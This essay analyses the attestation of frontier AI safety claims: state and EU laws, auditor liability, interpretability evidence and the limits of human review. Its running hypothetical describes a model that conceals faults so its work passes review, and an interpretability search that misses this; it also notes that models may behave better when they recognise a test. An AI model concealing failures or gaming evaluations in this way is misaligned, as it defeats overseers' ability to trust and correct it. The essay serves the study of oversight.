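Lawmakers are beginning to hold AI companies to what they publish about risk, but they rarely require companies to name an individual. Illinois, California and New York place the duty to make a statement on the company. Only Illinois requires the company to hire an outside auditor. The auditor signs a report on whether the company followed the rules, but a company can follow them all and still release a dangerous model.

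The three states put their heaviest duties on large frontier developers, meaning companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The table also covers two California laws about auditors, the European Union's AI Act, and an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

| Law or agreement | Who makes a statement | Who checks | What can follow if it is false or careless |
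|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 53 | Developer | No compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | No compulsory audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 813 | Verification organisations that choose to apply | State agency | Loss of official designation |
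| California AB 1405 | Auditors, from 2029 | State agency, after a complaint | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |
| EU AI Act | Developer | European Commission, plus outside evaluators under a voluntary code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Companies that signed | External auditor | No legal penalty |

### What the Illinois auditor signs

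The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315) requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a summary of its risk assessments and their results. From 2028, the developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result.

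The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations, and describes the methods and information used in the audit. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit.

Suppose the company in the hypothetical case had a framework that promised a search for hidden aims before every release. If the framework set no standard for the search, an auditor could certify compliance because the search took place, the agent filed its report and the officer signed, even if nobody had opened the feature labelled "polite refusal". The developer writes the framework, and a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

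Illinois gives the auditor unredacted copies of whatever the developer published under the Act, and any other material "reasonably necessary" for the audit. Because the audit only checks compliance, that probably doesn't include the model's activations. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, but the lead auditor doesn't need that expertise personally.

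The audit report could help the officer because it must assess the developer's internal controls, including how the developer designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for them. If the auditor found that the officer had one afternoon to read the agent's report and no power to delay the release, the auditor would have grounds to include that in the audit report.

### California's auditors and New York's contact person

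California's SB 53 (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*) requires much the same framework and summaries as Illinois does. A developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and disclose how much they were involved, which could be not at all.

Two further laws, both signed in September 2026, deal with the assessors. One, whose enacted text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which developers are not required to hire. Applicants must show their competence and submit the benchmarks, technologies and methods they propose to use. The organizations may charge market rates, but not fees that depend on the result. A misrepresentation in an audit report can count against their designation.

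An earlier draft of SB 813 might have protected developers from liability in lawsuits involving a certified model, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Under the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that a model caused harm, so the bank's customers could still argue that the audit had failed to examine what mattered.

AB 1405 comes closer to regulating attestation. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must explain the basis for any claim that their procedures are accurate, reliable or valid. Their reports must list anything in scope that they did not assess, and any material gaps in their evidence or access. They must also sign and date a statement that they conducted the audit as the law requires, and keep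 the supporting documents for at least ten years.

Under these rules, an auditor of the hypothetical search could hardly leave out the 40% of features on which nobody had measured the pipeline's accuracy. By signing, the auditor still vouches only for how the audit was conducted, not for the model.

The law also bars auditors from evaluating systems they helped to build, and from assigning an audit to anyone who held a position of responsibility in the relevant area at the audited company within the past year. These rules suit people better than software, since an auditor could apparently pay to use the developer's language model as an interpretability agent on that developer's next model and still formally count as independent.

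During the debate on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce said the bill was premature because AI auditing had no objective standards for judging auditors' quality. She warned that a register without such standards "will breed distrust", Citizen Portal reported. The final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but there may be few for searches of a model's internals.

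The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53, but it requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and file a disclosure statement with the state's financial regulator. The statement must name a contact person to receive the government's questions. Illinois also requires a contact person, but neither state requires that person to vouch for anything.

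New York's law also explicitly preserves a large developer's ability to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. That argument would be useful to a company that had spread its safety judgment across many people and programs.

### Europe, and a promise at the White House

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of turnover for intentionally or negligently giving it incorrect or misleading information. For a big company, that is much more than any fine under the American laws. In Illinois,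 for example, a first fine of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the state counts as large.

The few companies with duties under Article 55 can show that they comply by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary on Kris Yotam's wiki, the chapter requires independent external evaluators to test a model unless the developer can't appoint a qualified one or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies.

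The second exemption could let small increases in risk add up, as could Anthropic's comparisons with its earlier models. It also depends partly on comparable benchmark performance, and a model with a hidden aim could match its predecessor on every benchmark.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit described it as legally unenforceable. It gives nobody a right to sue, but a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might face a complaint under ordinary consumer law.

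### When is a wrong statement unlawful?

Illinois, California and New York forbid developers to make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage it. All three exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. California's legislature added that exemption by amendment and reduced the maximum fine from $10 million, according to a State Assembly analysis.

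The exemption requires a statement to be reasonable as well as honest. The officer may sincerely have believed that the model had no hidden aims. But if the company knew that its pipeline had been accurate only on features people already understood, it may have been unreasonable to publish "no sign of hidden aims" without that qualification. On this reading, the states punish the company, though not the officer, for careless statements as well as lies.

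The definition of catastrophic risk is a larger obstacle. In Illinois and New York, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in one incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A payment fault at one bank would probably not meet this definition. A general statement about hidden aims might still count as a statement about evading control, but a court would have to decide.

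Even then, the customers would receive nothing directly. State attorneys general bring the cases. According to Wilson Sonsini, Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits under these laws, but California does not. Customers can still sue under other law, such as contract or negligence, which the Illinois and New York acts leave intact.

An attorney general also needs to find out that a statement was unreasonable, which the published summary won't show. Illinois's law helps somewhat by letting employees who assess safety risks report anonymously within a large developer. The developer must update them monthly and pass the reports to its officers and directors every quarter. A researcher who knew where the 95% came from could use that channel or go to the Attorney General. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

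### Does any of this cover interpretability?

The operative sections of the Illinois act, SB 813 and AB 1405 don't mention interpretability, and neither do the main section of SB 53 or New York's rules on what developers must publish. None of them sets rules for evidence produced by an AI system. Developers must disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but not to what extent language models did. The company in the hypothetical case could therefore publish the agent's conclusion as its own.

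Illinois requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The legislature so expected software to read the summaries, but it did not address whether software could write them.

The EU AI Act's requirement to use state-of-the-art evaluation tools could come to include interpretability without an amendment. If most leading developers examined a model's internals before release, a developer that did not would have to explain why. The requirement could also count against the hypothetical officer, since a regulator might question whether a search with an unmeasured error rate is state of the art.

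### What outside evaluators agree to say

Evaluators who already work with AI companies tend to promise less than readers might assume. METR, the nonprofit that declined to assess the alignment of Claude Opus 5.5, has been fairly open about what its conclusions depend on. Its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 relied on assurances from the company, for example about whether anything in training had made the model's written reasoning less informative. METR could not check all of these assurances, so it presented them as assumptions. It also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication.

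Later that year, METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. It is useful and unusual for a reviewer to accept a company's conclusion without accepting all its reasons. However, Anthropic wrote the argument that METR reviewed and collected most of the evidence.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, has never offered to certify them. The British government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and said then that its evaluations would not be comprehensive and were not meant to designate any system as safe. A company that cites the institute's testing as proof of safety is therefore claiming more than the institute does.

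The news agency ANI reported that Dario Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator could ask why the agent had left a feature off its list while there was still time to investigate. But after working beside the same researchers for months, the evaluator could also become more reluctant to embarrass them. The two chief executives promised access, which does not commit any evaluator to sign anything.

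Outside checks vary widely, so readers need a way to tell a week of testing from a year of investigation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit can support. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify a company's claims, using methods meant to withstand deception. Because the levels don't measure how well a company did, it could receive a bad result from a thorough audit.

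Under such a scheme, METR's reliance on unverified assurances would affect the audit's level and would also be disclosed in footnotes. An interpretability audit at the top level would have to withstand deception by the model as well as by employees, and the model's deception is harder to plan for. The proposal also discusses the risks of companies paying their own auditors, which both Illinois and California allow.

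### To whom does an auditor answer?

If the company had hired an auditor who carelessly approved the statement about hidden aims, it could sue the auditor for breach of contract. The bank and its customers would have no contract with the auditor. Two famous cases about accountants show why the lack of a contract matters.

In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Company. Touche supplied 32 certified copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders, but without knowing which ones. The balance sheet reported a net worth of about $1 million, but Stern was insolvent and had inflated its accounts with fictitious sales. Ultramares relied on the certificate to lend Stern money, and lost it.

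New York's highest court held that the accountants were not liable to Ultramares for negligence. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared "a liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". If everyone who read the certificate could sue, a single careless mistake could ruin a firm.

The less famous half of the judgment, in which Cardozo allowed a fraud claim to go to a new trial, bears more directly on attestation. The accountants had certified, as a fact within their own knowledge, that the balance sheet agreed with the company's books. If they had no such knowledge, sincere belief would not excuse them, because they had pretended to know something they did not. An officer or auditor who writes "the model has no hidden aims" on the strength of an agent's summary takes much the same risk, but could truthfully write that the agent reported none.

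*Caparo v. Dickman* (1990) reached a similar result in Britain. Caparo owned shares in the electronics maker Fidelity. It bought more and then took Fidelity over after reading accounts that the firm Touche Ross had audited. The accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, although Fidelity had allegedly made a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care as an investor. The law required the audit so that shareholders as a body could supervise the directors, whereas Caparo had used it to decide what to buy. An auditor would normally owe a duty only if it knew that a particular person or group would receive its statement in connection with a particular kind of transaction and would be likely to rely on it.

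Applied to AI, the reasoning protects auditors from claims by most of the public, because millions of people may use a model and any of them can read a published audit summary. The bank might have a stronger claim than its customers, who probably never saw the report. If the auditor had prepared its report for banks deciding whether to buy the coding assistant, it would have known who would read the report and why. An auditor under the Illinois act could also argue, following *Caparo*, that the audit was meant to check compliance with the act, not to guide anyone's purchase.

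But both cases were about money lost through relying on a document, and courts have been more willing to protect people from physical injury. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), England's Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a small home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed. The passenger had not relied on the certificate in any commercial sense and may never have read it, but the aircraft had been allowed to fly because the inspector approved it.

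An audit that decides whether a company may release a model is more like that inspection than an audit of a balance sheet, at least when the model controls something that can injure people. But in *Marc Rich v. Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the House of Lords refused to hold a ship inspector's organisation liable to the owners of cargo that sank with the ship, partly because of the organisation's public role in maritime safety and the existing arrangements for sharing losses at sea. AI auditors could also point to a public role in safety, but they would struggle to make the second argument because there is no settled arrangement for sharing losses caused by AI.

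Even a claimant to whom an AI auditor owed a duty would still have to prove carelessness.

### Machine-made evidence in court

Suppose the customers sue the company, and the company offers the agent's report to prove that the model had no hidden aims. American federal courts have rules for expert witnesses, but the agent is not a witness and nobody can cross-examine it. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if a human giving the same evidence would count as an expert. The evidence would have to help the court, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

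The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence published the proposal in August 2025 and took public comments until February 2026. The proposal also needs approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress can block it. It does not bind any court now and, on the ordinary timetable, could not take effect before December 2027.

Under the proposal, the company would have trouble using the agent's report as evidence. A judge could ask how often the method finds hidden aims when they exist, and the company would have no figure for models like its own. It could call an interpretability researcher to testify instead, but the judge would then ask the same question under the existing rule on experts. The company might avoid both rules by offering the report only to show what the officer had read before signing. That would help to prove good faith, but not that the model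 was safe.

### Should auditors pay even when they were careful?

Under strict liability, an auditor who approved the statement would have to compensate people harmed by an AI's hidden aim, even if the audit had been careful. The main argument for this is that victims would not have to prove carelessness, which a clean report does not reveal. Auditors would decide for themselves how much checking is worth paying for, and would have a reason to demand better access and to refuse work without it.

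A cap on liability can keep an auditor in business but remove most of its financial reason to check more carefully. Suppose an auditor charges $2 million to approve a model that has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that causes $1 billion in losses. Under full liability, the auditor's expected liability is $10 million, five times its fee, so it has to charge far more or turn down the work. If extra checks would reduce the chance to 0.6%, they would save the auditor $4 million on average, and it should be willing to spend up to that amount on them. If the law caps liability at ten times the fee, the same checks save it only $80,000 on average.

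Bankruptcy caps an auditing firm's losses anyway. A firm with $50 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the extra checks are worth $200,000 to it, not $4 million. Insurance would help if insurers could estimate the risk, but they would need detection rates that researchers don't have. Insurers might also face losses all at once, since every customer would have the same model with the same flaw.

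Many auditors facing such liability would protect themselves with general disclaimers. They could write that the audit guarantees nothing, that readers rely on it at their own risk, and that AI systems may behave unpredictably. These statements may be true, but a reader learns nothing about the model from them. A specific limitation, such as "the search found three of five planted aims, and nobody has measured its accuracy on 40% of features", also protects the auditor and gives a buyer useful information. AB 1405 requires auditors to identify specific gaps, which pushes them towards limitations of this kind.

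Other auditors would leave. Under the Illinois act, a large developer that fails to obtain an audit faces a fine, and there is no exemption for one that can't find a willing auditor. The European code has such an exemption, but this means a developer can benefit from a shortage of evaluators.

Cardozo's distinction suggests a narrower use of strict liability. Auditors could be liable without proof of fault for facts they state as their own knowledge, such as which version they examined, which tests they ran and how many planted aims the search found. They control all of these and can check them before signing. They could be liable for their opinion of what the results mean only if they were careless, and only to readers for whom they wrote the report or people whom the model physically injured. Strict liability for describing their own tests correctly would force few auditors out of the market.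 If no available method could have found a hidden aim, the bank's customers would recover nothing from the auditor, and any compensation would have to come from the company that sold the model.

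## What should a signatory have before signing?

The American state laws excuse a wrong statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, but they don't specify what would make a statement about a model's internals reasonable. Three papers from 2026 propose what should be in place before an officer signs. Each addresses a different concern, so an officer could meet one paper's requirements and still not meet those of the other two.

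### Three proposals from 2026

Dykstra assumes that nobody will ever fully understand a large software system, least of all one that AI agents help to write and check. What matters is whether anyone can answer for the part that people do understand. The paper sets six conditions for "accountable partial understanding":

- The claim has a stated scope and stated assumptions.
- People can inspect the evidence without relying on the agent that made the claim.
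- A person or post is responsible for accepting the evidence and answering challenges.
- A record lists what nobody has tested or explained.
- Whoever receives the information can act on it, for example by delaying a release.
- The organisation notices when a change makes old evidence invalid.

The officer's statement that the model shows no sign of hidden aims fails most of these requirements. It has no stated scope, its evidence comes from the agent that drew the conclusion, and nobody has recorded that the pipeline's accuracy is unknown on 40% of features. The company did make someone responsible, at least formally, by having the officer sign.

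Dykstra wants organisations to keep a register of residual unknowns, the things their evidence leaves untested or unexplained. Each entry is tied to a particular claim, has an owner and leads to a response, such as more testing or a narrower release. Entries can expire, because people may reasonably tolerate an unknown during an emergency but not for years afterwards. Dykstra admits that the register will be incomplete.

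Dykstra also proposes two tests of whether such arrangements work. Evidence linkage measures whether someone can trace each claim to inspectable evidence, explicit assumptions and a responsible person. Invalidation latency is how long the organisation takes to notice that its earlier understanding no longer applies. An auditor could measure this latency by replacing the explainer model on a Monday without telling anyone. If staff mark the old accuracy figures as out of date on Thursday, the latency is three days, and a release on Wednesday would have relied on invalid evidence.

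In their November survey, Barez and colleagues address the narrower problem of how far to trust an interpretability pipeline, and propose five layers of safeguards. In the first, experts review a random sample of explanations, for example 5%, spread across feature types and difficulty levels. The experts don't know which explanations came from the random sample, which an automated check flagged and which had already passed other tests.

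In the next layer, software generates each explanation several times, with different settings or explainer models, and sends disagreements for review. It also tests some explanations by intervening in the model. In the third layer, auditors test the pipeline on features they have built to produce wrong explanations. The fourth layer requires the pipeline to report an estimated error rate and a calibrated confidence level with every finding. About 90% of the explanations it gives 90% confidence should be correct.

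The last layer is for regulators, who should treat an automated explanation as a hypothesis until a person or a causal test has validated it. They should also re-evaluate old findings when the pipeline or the model changes. They should not extrapolate beyond what people have validated, because the error rate in the fourth layer comes partly from features that people already understand, as the 95% in the hypothetical case did.

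In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) focus more on what the model will be used for than on the pipeline. They argue that mechanistic evidence alone should not be enough to approve a deployment, and that permission should be given for a particular use because models are better at some tasks than others. In one field experiment they cite, AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to get a more complex one right. They also point out that hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think, relying instead on examinations, supervision, liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

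Knowing what a model represents may not be enough to control what it does. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study that found a 53-point gap between how well researchers could detect information about hazards inside a model and how well the model's output reflected it.

They propose a measure called Verification Coverage, which has six components:

| Component | Question about the deployment |
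|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much real use falls within the authorised purpose? |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs? |
| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone detect failures after release? |
| Accountability clarity | Is a named party responsible? |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? |
| Revocation readiness | Are there set triggers for withdrawing permission? |

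Each component v₁ to v₆ scores 1 if it is present and well enough documented, and 0 if not. The result that counts is the lowest score:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

A company with everything except a withdrawal procedure would average 0.83 but get a VC of 0, so its deployment would not be authorised. A VC of 1 only allows the institution in charge to consider the deployment.

This rule is strict. Konrad and colleagues cite a review that found a prospective study for monitoring after release in the documents of only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States. If regulators had required such a study, they would have had to reject the other 630, including some that probably help patients. The rule is also lenient in one way, because it sets no minimum quality for a check. An evaluator could give a 1 for verifier strength to a search that misses half of all hidden aims.

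Critics may object that interpretability is necessary for detecting deceptive aims. Konrad and colleagues concede that it is plausibly the most direct signal of such aims, but deny that this makes it sufficient. They also accept that some uses have no adequate verifier. In those cases, they would not allow a model to act autonomously where the consequences are serious, but would still let it support decisions by a named, accountable person. On that view, the bank in the hypothetical case could have let the assistant suggest payment code for an engineer to approve, but not change the code by itself.

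The proposals compare as follows:

| | Accountable partial understanding | Five-layer safeguards | Verification Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | What an organisation understands about a system | A pipeline and its findings | One use of a model |
| If something is missing | Record it, give it an owner and respond | Treat the finding as a hypothesis | Withhold permission |
| After a change | Measure how soon anyone notices | Re-evaluate old findings | Restrict or withdraw the use if it meets a set trigger |

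None of the three papers tests its own proposal. Dykstra calls accountable partial understanding "a framework, not a completed method". Konrad and colleagues rate five existing regimes, including medicine and credit, but call the ratings illustrative and say that Verification Coverage is not a validated score. Barez and colleagues also present their safeguards as a proposal, but in enough detail to work out the resources required.

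### What can a sample of labels show?

Five percent of the 1,000,000 labels in the hypothetical case is 50,000. Spending three minutes on each, enough time to look at the passages behind it, would take 2,500 hours. A team of 25 could finish in about twelve and a half working days.

The company would then have an accurate estimate of its overall error rate. If 5% of labels were wrong, the sample would contain about 2,500 wrong ones, and the estimate would probably be within 0.2 percentage points of the truth. But the bank's customers lost money because of one label, "polite refusal", and a random 5% sample has only a 5% chance of including it. To raise that chance to 95%, reviewers would have to read 950,000 labels, which would take one person almost 24 years.

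The company might instead check 100 of the 2,000 labels on the agent's list and find no errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a standard formula for this situation in a discussion of AI-written drafts. After k checks with no failures, the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

or roughly 3/k. For 100 checks, that is 2.95%, or 59 labels out of 2,000. The formula treats the supply of labels as endless, though, and this list is finite. If K labels on the list are wrong, the exact chance of drawing none of them is

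C(2000 − K, 100) / C(2000, 100)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. This chance stays above 5% until K reaches 58, so up to 57 labels could still be wrong.

Reading the whole list would take just 100 hours, so there is little reason to sample it. But that would only correct wrong labels that cause the search to include features unrelated to deception. A wrong label among the other 998,000 can still cause the search to miss deception altogether, as happened with "polite refusal".

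Reviewers could look for those features by their activity and ignore the labels at first. Researchers could train copies of the model to hide failures, compare the copies' activations when they hide failures with those on similar tasks where nothing is hidden, and pick out the 1,000 unlisted features that differ most. Reading about those features would take 50 hours and would have had a good chance of turning up the one labeled "polite refusal", which was active whenever the model hid a failure. This works only for kinds of concealment that researchers can produce on demand. To measure how well the improved search performs, they would also need examples they had not used to build it.

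### Do human reviewers catch machine errors?

These calculations assume that a reviewer will recognise a wrong label when they read it. Research on human oversight gives reason to doubt this. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argued that human oversight doesn't reliably protect people from bad algorithms, and that policies requiring it can therefore do harm by giving officials a false sense of security and an excuse to adopt flawed systems.

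Programmers in a recent experiment faced a problem similar to the officer's. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it had a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Many checked the code, but their checks were too generic to expose the defect. Some found evidence of it but misread it. In earlier interviews, one person admitted to not looking through much of an agent's work "unless it is not working".

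If an explainer wrongly writes "polite refusal" as a label, nothing crashes, so the error can go unnoticed. The result also weakens the case for the compromise in which the assistant only suggests payment code and the bank's engineer is the safeguard, because the model had concealed the fault so that its work would pass review.

Citations can make this worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the original answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

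These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers appeared to have support. Still, an interpretability report contains many citations, and in Yoo's experiment a report could cite evidence from the wrong case without any warning.

Other studies point the same way:

- Experts who reviewed AI judgments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of correct outputs, according to *EduPanel* (2026). They seldom changed their own ratings afterwards.
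- *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people missed small but important errors in records of an agent's actions. A better interface made them faster and more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.
- Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, let people without specialist knowledge research an older model's answers online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

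Some results are much more encouraging. In a randomised trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that wrong advice overturned an accurate judgment in 38 of 560 assessments of tissue samples (about 7%).

The contrast arises partly because the pathology figures are shares of all cases, including the many in which the AI was right. Counted that way, the physicians in Chanda's study abandoned a correct answer in only 23 of 736 decisions, about 3%. That is the right figure for a hospital deciding whether to buy the system, but an officer who needs to know whether reviewers will stop a wrong label should look at the cases in which the AI was wrong.

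Reviewers also do better when they can check a claim against a source that settles it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking court files with an assistant that linked its answers to the documents. They made 62% fewer errors about one type of balance and worked more than 25% faster on average. Someone reviewing a feature's label can read the passages that activated the feature, but no document states what the feature does inside the model.

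The company can measure how often its reviewers catch wrong labels by slipping some it knows to be wrong into their work. If they catch 44%, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, up to about 130 labels on the list could be wrong even though the check of 100 found no errors, instead of up to 57. The chance that the big random sample exposes "polite refusal" as wrong would fall from 5% to 2.2%.

Telling reviewers that the labels are 95% accurate is probably a mistake. Lijo told an AI reviewer that a drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it actually did. Compared with when it knew the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. Lijo tested one model and no people, so the result is only suggestive, but blind review would avoid the problem with little extra effort.

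Involving people earlier may also help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs and need to supervise agents while they work. In the hypothetical case, a researcher could question the agent's choice of features before the release tests begin.

Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* suggests judging an explanation by whether it lets an expert notice that something is wrong. The paper is a research agenda, and the system it describes doesn't exist yet, but a company could apply the criterion to the officer's briefing now. A colleague would plant a serious flaw in a practice copy, such as evidence from another model, and see whether the officer finds it. If the officer misses it, the briefing needs to change before anyone signs.

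### Why absence is hard to sign for

Researchers need only one good example to show that a model contains something. For instance, they can publish a feature that seems to drive deception, and others can suppress it and see what changes. A claim that a model lacks some aim can't be supported by an example, so it depends on how much of the model the search covered and whether the search would have detected the aim if it were there. A single counterexample would refute such a claim.

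A stronger claim also needs many more clean tests. If the bank wants 95% confidence that the assistant conceals a fault in fewer than one task in 10,000, Lijo's rule requires about 30,000 tasks without a concealed fault, assuming testers notice every concealed fault. If we instead assume they notice 58%, the best success rate in *AuditBench*, they need about 52,000 tasks. No number of tests is enough if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, or if the bank's work differs from the test tasks.

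Interpretability was supposed to find a model's aim before the model acted on it, but so far researchers can measure how often it does so only on aims they have planted.

It would help if an officer could give a third answer besides "safe" and "unsafe". *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes three possible verdicts when checking whether an AI agent followed a rule: it complied, it violated the rule, or the records are insufficient to decide. The paper proves that if the records leave out a field that the rule depends on, no quantity of other records will settle the question. For the 40% of features on which nobody has measured accuracy, the honest verdict on hidden aims is that the records are insufficient to decide.

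The officer can much more safely sign a statement about the search itself, because the company has records of what it ran and what it found.

### Four signatures and the joins between them

No single person at the company is well placed to vouch for every step from the model's activations to its release, so the company could divide the attestation among four people.

| Signatory | Signs that | Needs to have |
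|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researcher (method) | The pipeline finds stated kinds of feature at stated rates | Results on control models and blind reviews of labels |
| Engineer (run) | The company ran that pipeline on this version, and the log is complete | Version records and a log that nobody can alter unnoticed |
| Head of safety (inference) | The results support the safety claim under listed assumptions | Access to the evidence and the authority to weaken the claim |
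| Officer (decision) | The remaining risk is acceptable for stated uses | Time, and the authority to refuse |

Each signatory would sign something they could explain under questioning, as Lackey thought Derek's specialist should be able to do. Konrad and colleagues similarly want evaluators to judge only failures they are competent to detect, and want named minority reports when evaluators disagree.

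The engineer's part is more than clerical. If the agent tried three thresholds and reported only the one that no feature exceeded, a log of the last attempt would show no problem. Nian and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent's email is blocked, the agent rewrites it and a person approves the new version, but the record shows only the email that was sent. They want logs to include retries, approvals and handovers.

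They also grade how well a log resists tampering. At the lowest grade, anyone with access can change an entry without detection. At a higher grade, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so an entry changed later no longer matches its fingerprint. At the highest, digital signatures let outsiders verify the log. In their test, checking each action in advance and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is a poor reason not to do it.

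The obvious objection to dividing an attestation is that it scatters responsibility. The four signatories could write:

- The pipeline labels 95% of features correctly, among features like those in the test.
- None of the 2,000 listed features exceeded the threshold.
- If the labels and the list are right, the results show no sign of hidden aims.
- If there is no sign of hidden aims, the risk is acceptable.

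Each of these statements could be true or at least defensible, and the company could still release a model with a hidden aim, because the failure is in how the statements connect. The researcher's condition, "among features like those in the test", disappeared before the head of safety wrote the third sentence, and nobody signed a statement that the labels and the list were right. Dykstra recognises that somebody has to put the partial understandings together, but leaves open who is accountable for that person.

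Somebody has to check each of the three points where one person's work relies on another's. The pipeline the engineer ran, including the version of the explainer, must be the one the researcher tested. The results must meet every condition in the head of safety's argument. The tests must have covered every use the officer approves.

The officer is the best person to answer for all three, because only the officer receives every statement and can stop the release. To do this, the officer has to read four short statements side by side and ask, for example, whether the 2,000 features are like those in the test, which takes no skill in interpreting features. An officer who can't get an answer shouldn't sign.

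The company can make this easier by having each signatory countersign the sentence in which the next person relies on their work. The researcher would have to approve the words "if the labels and the list are right" and would probably ask what happened to the other 40%. If the researcher refuses to countersign, the refusal goes into the file the officer reads.

This again puts a lot of weight on one person. If the officer had no time and no power to refuse, the arrangement would only create a more elaborate moral crumple zone. But the other three signatories still answer for what they signed, and the officer answers for something he or she can check. The board answers for the officer, because it made the appointment and decided how much time and authority the job would carry.

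### A broad attestation and a narrow one

The officer originally signed this:

> The model shows no sign of hidden aims.

Here is a statement that the officer could defend. All the new details in it are invented.

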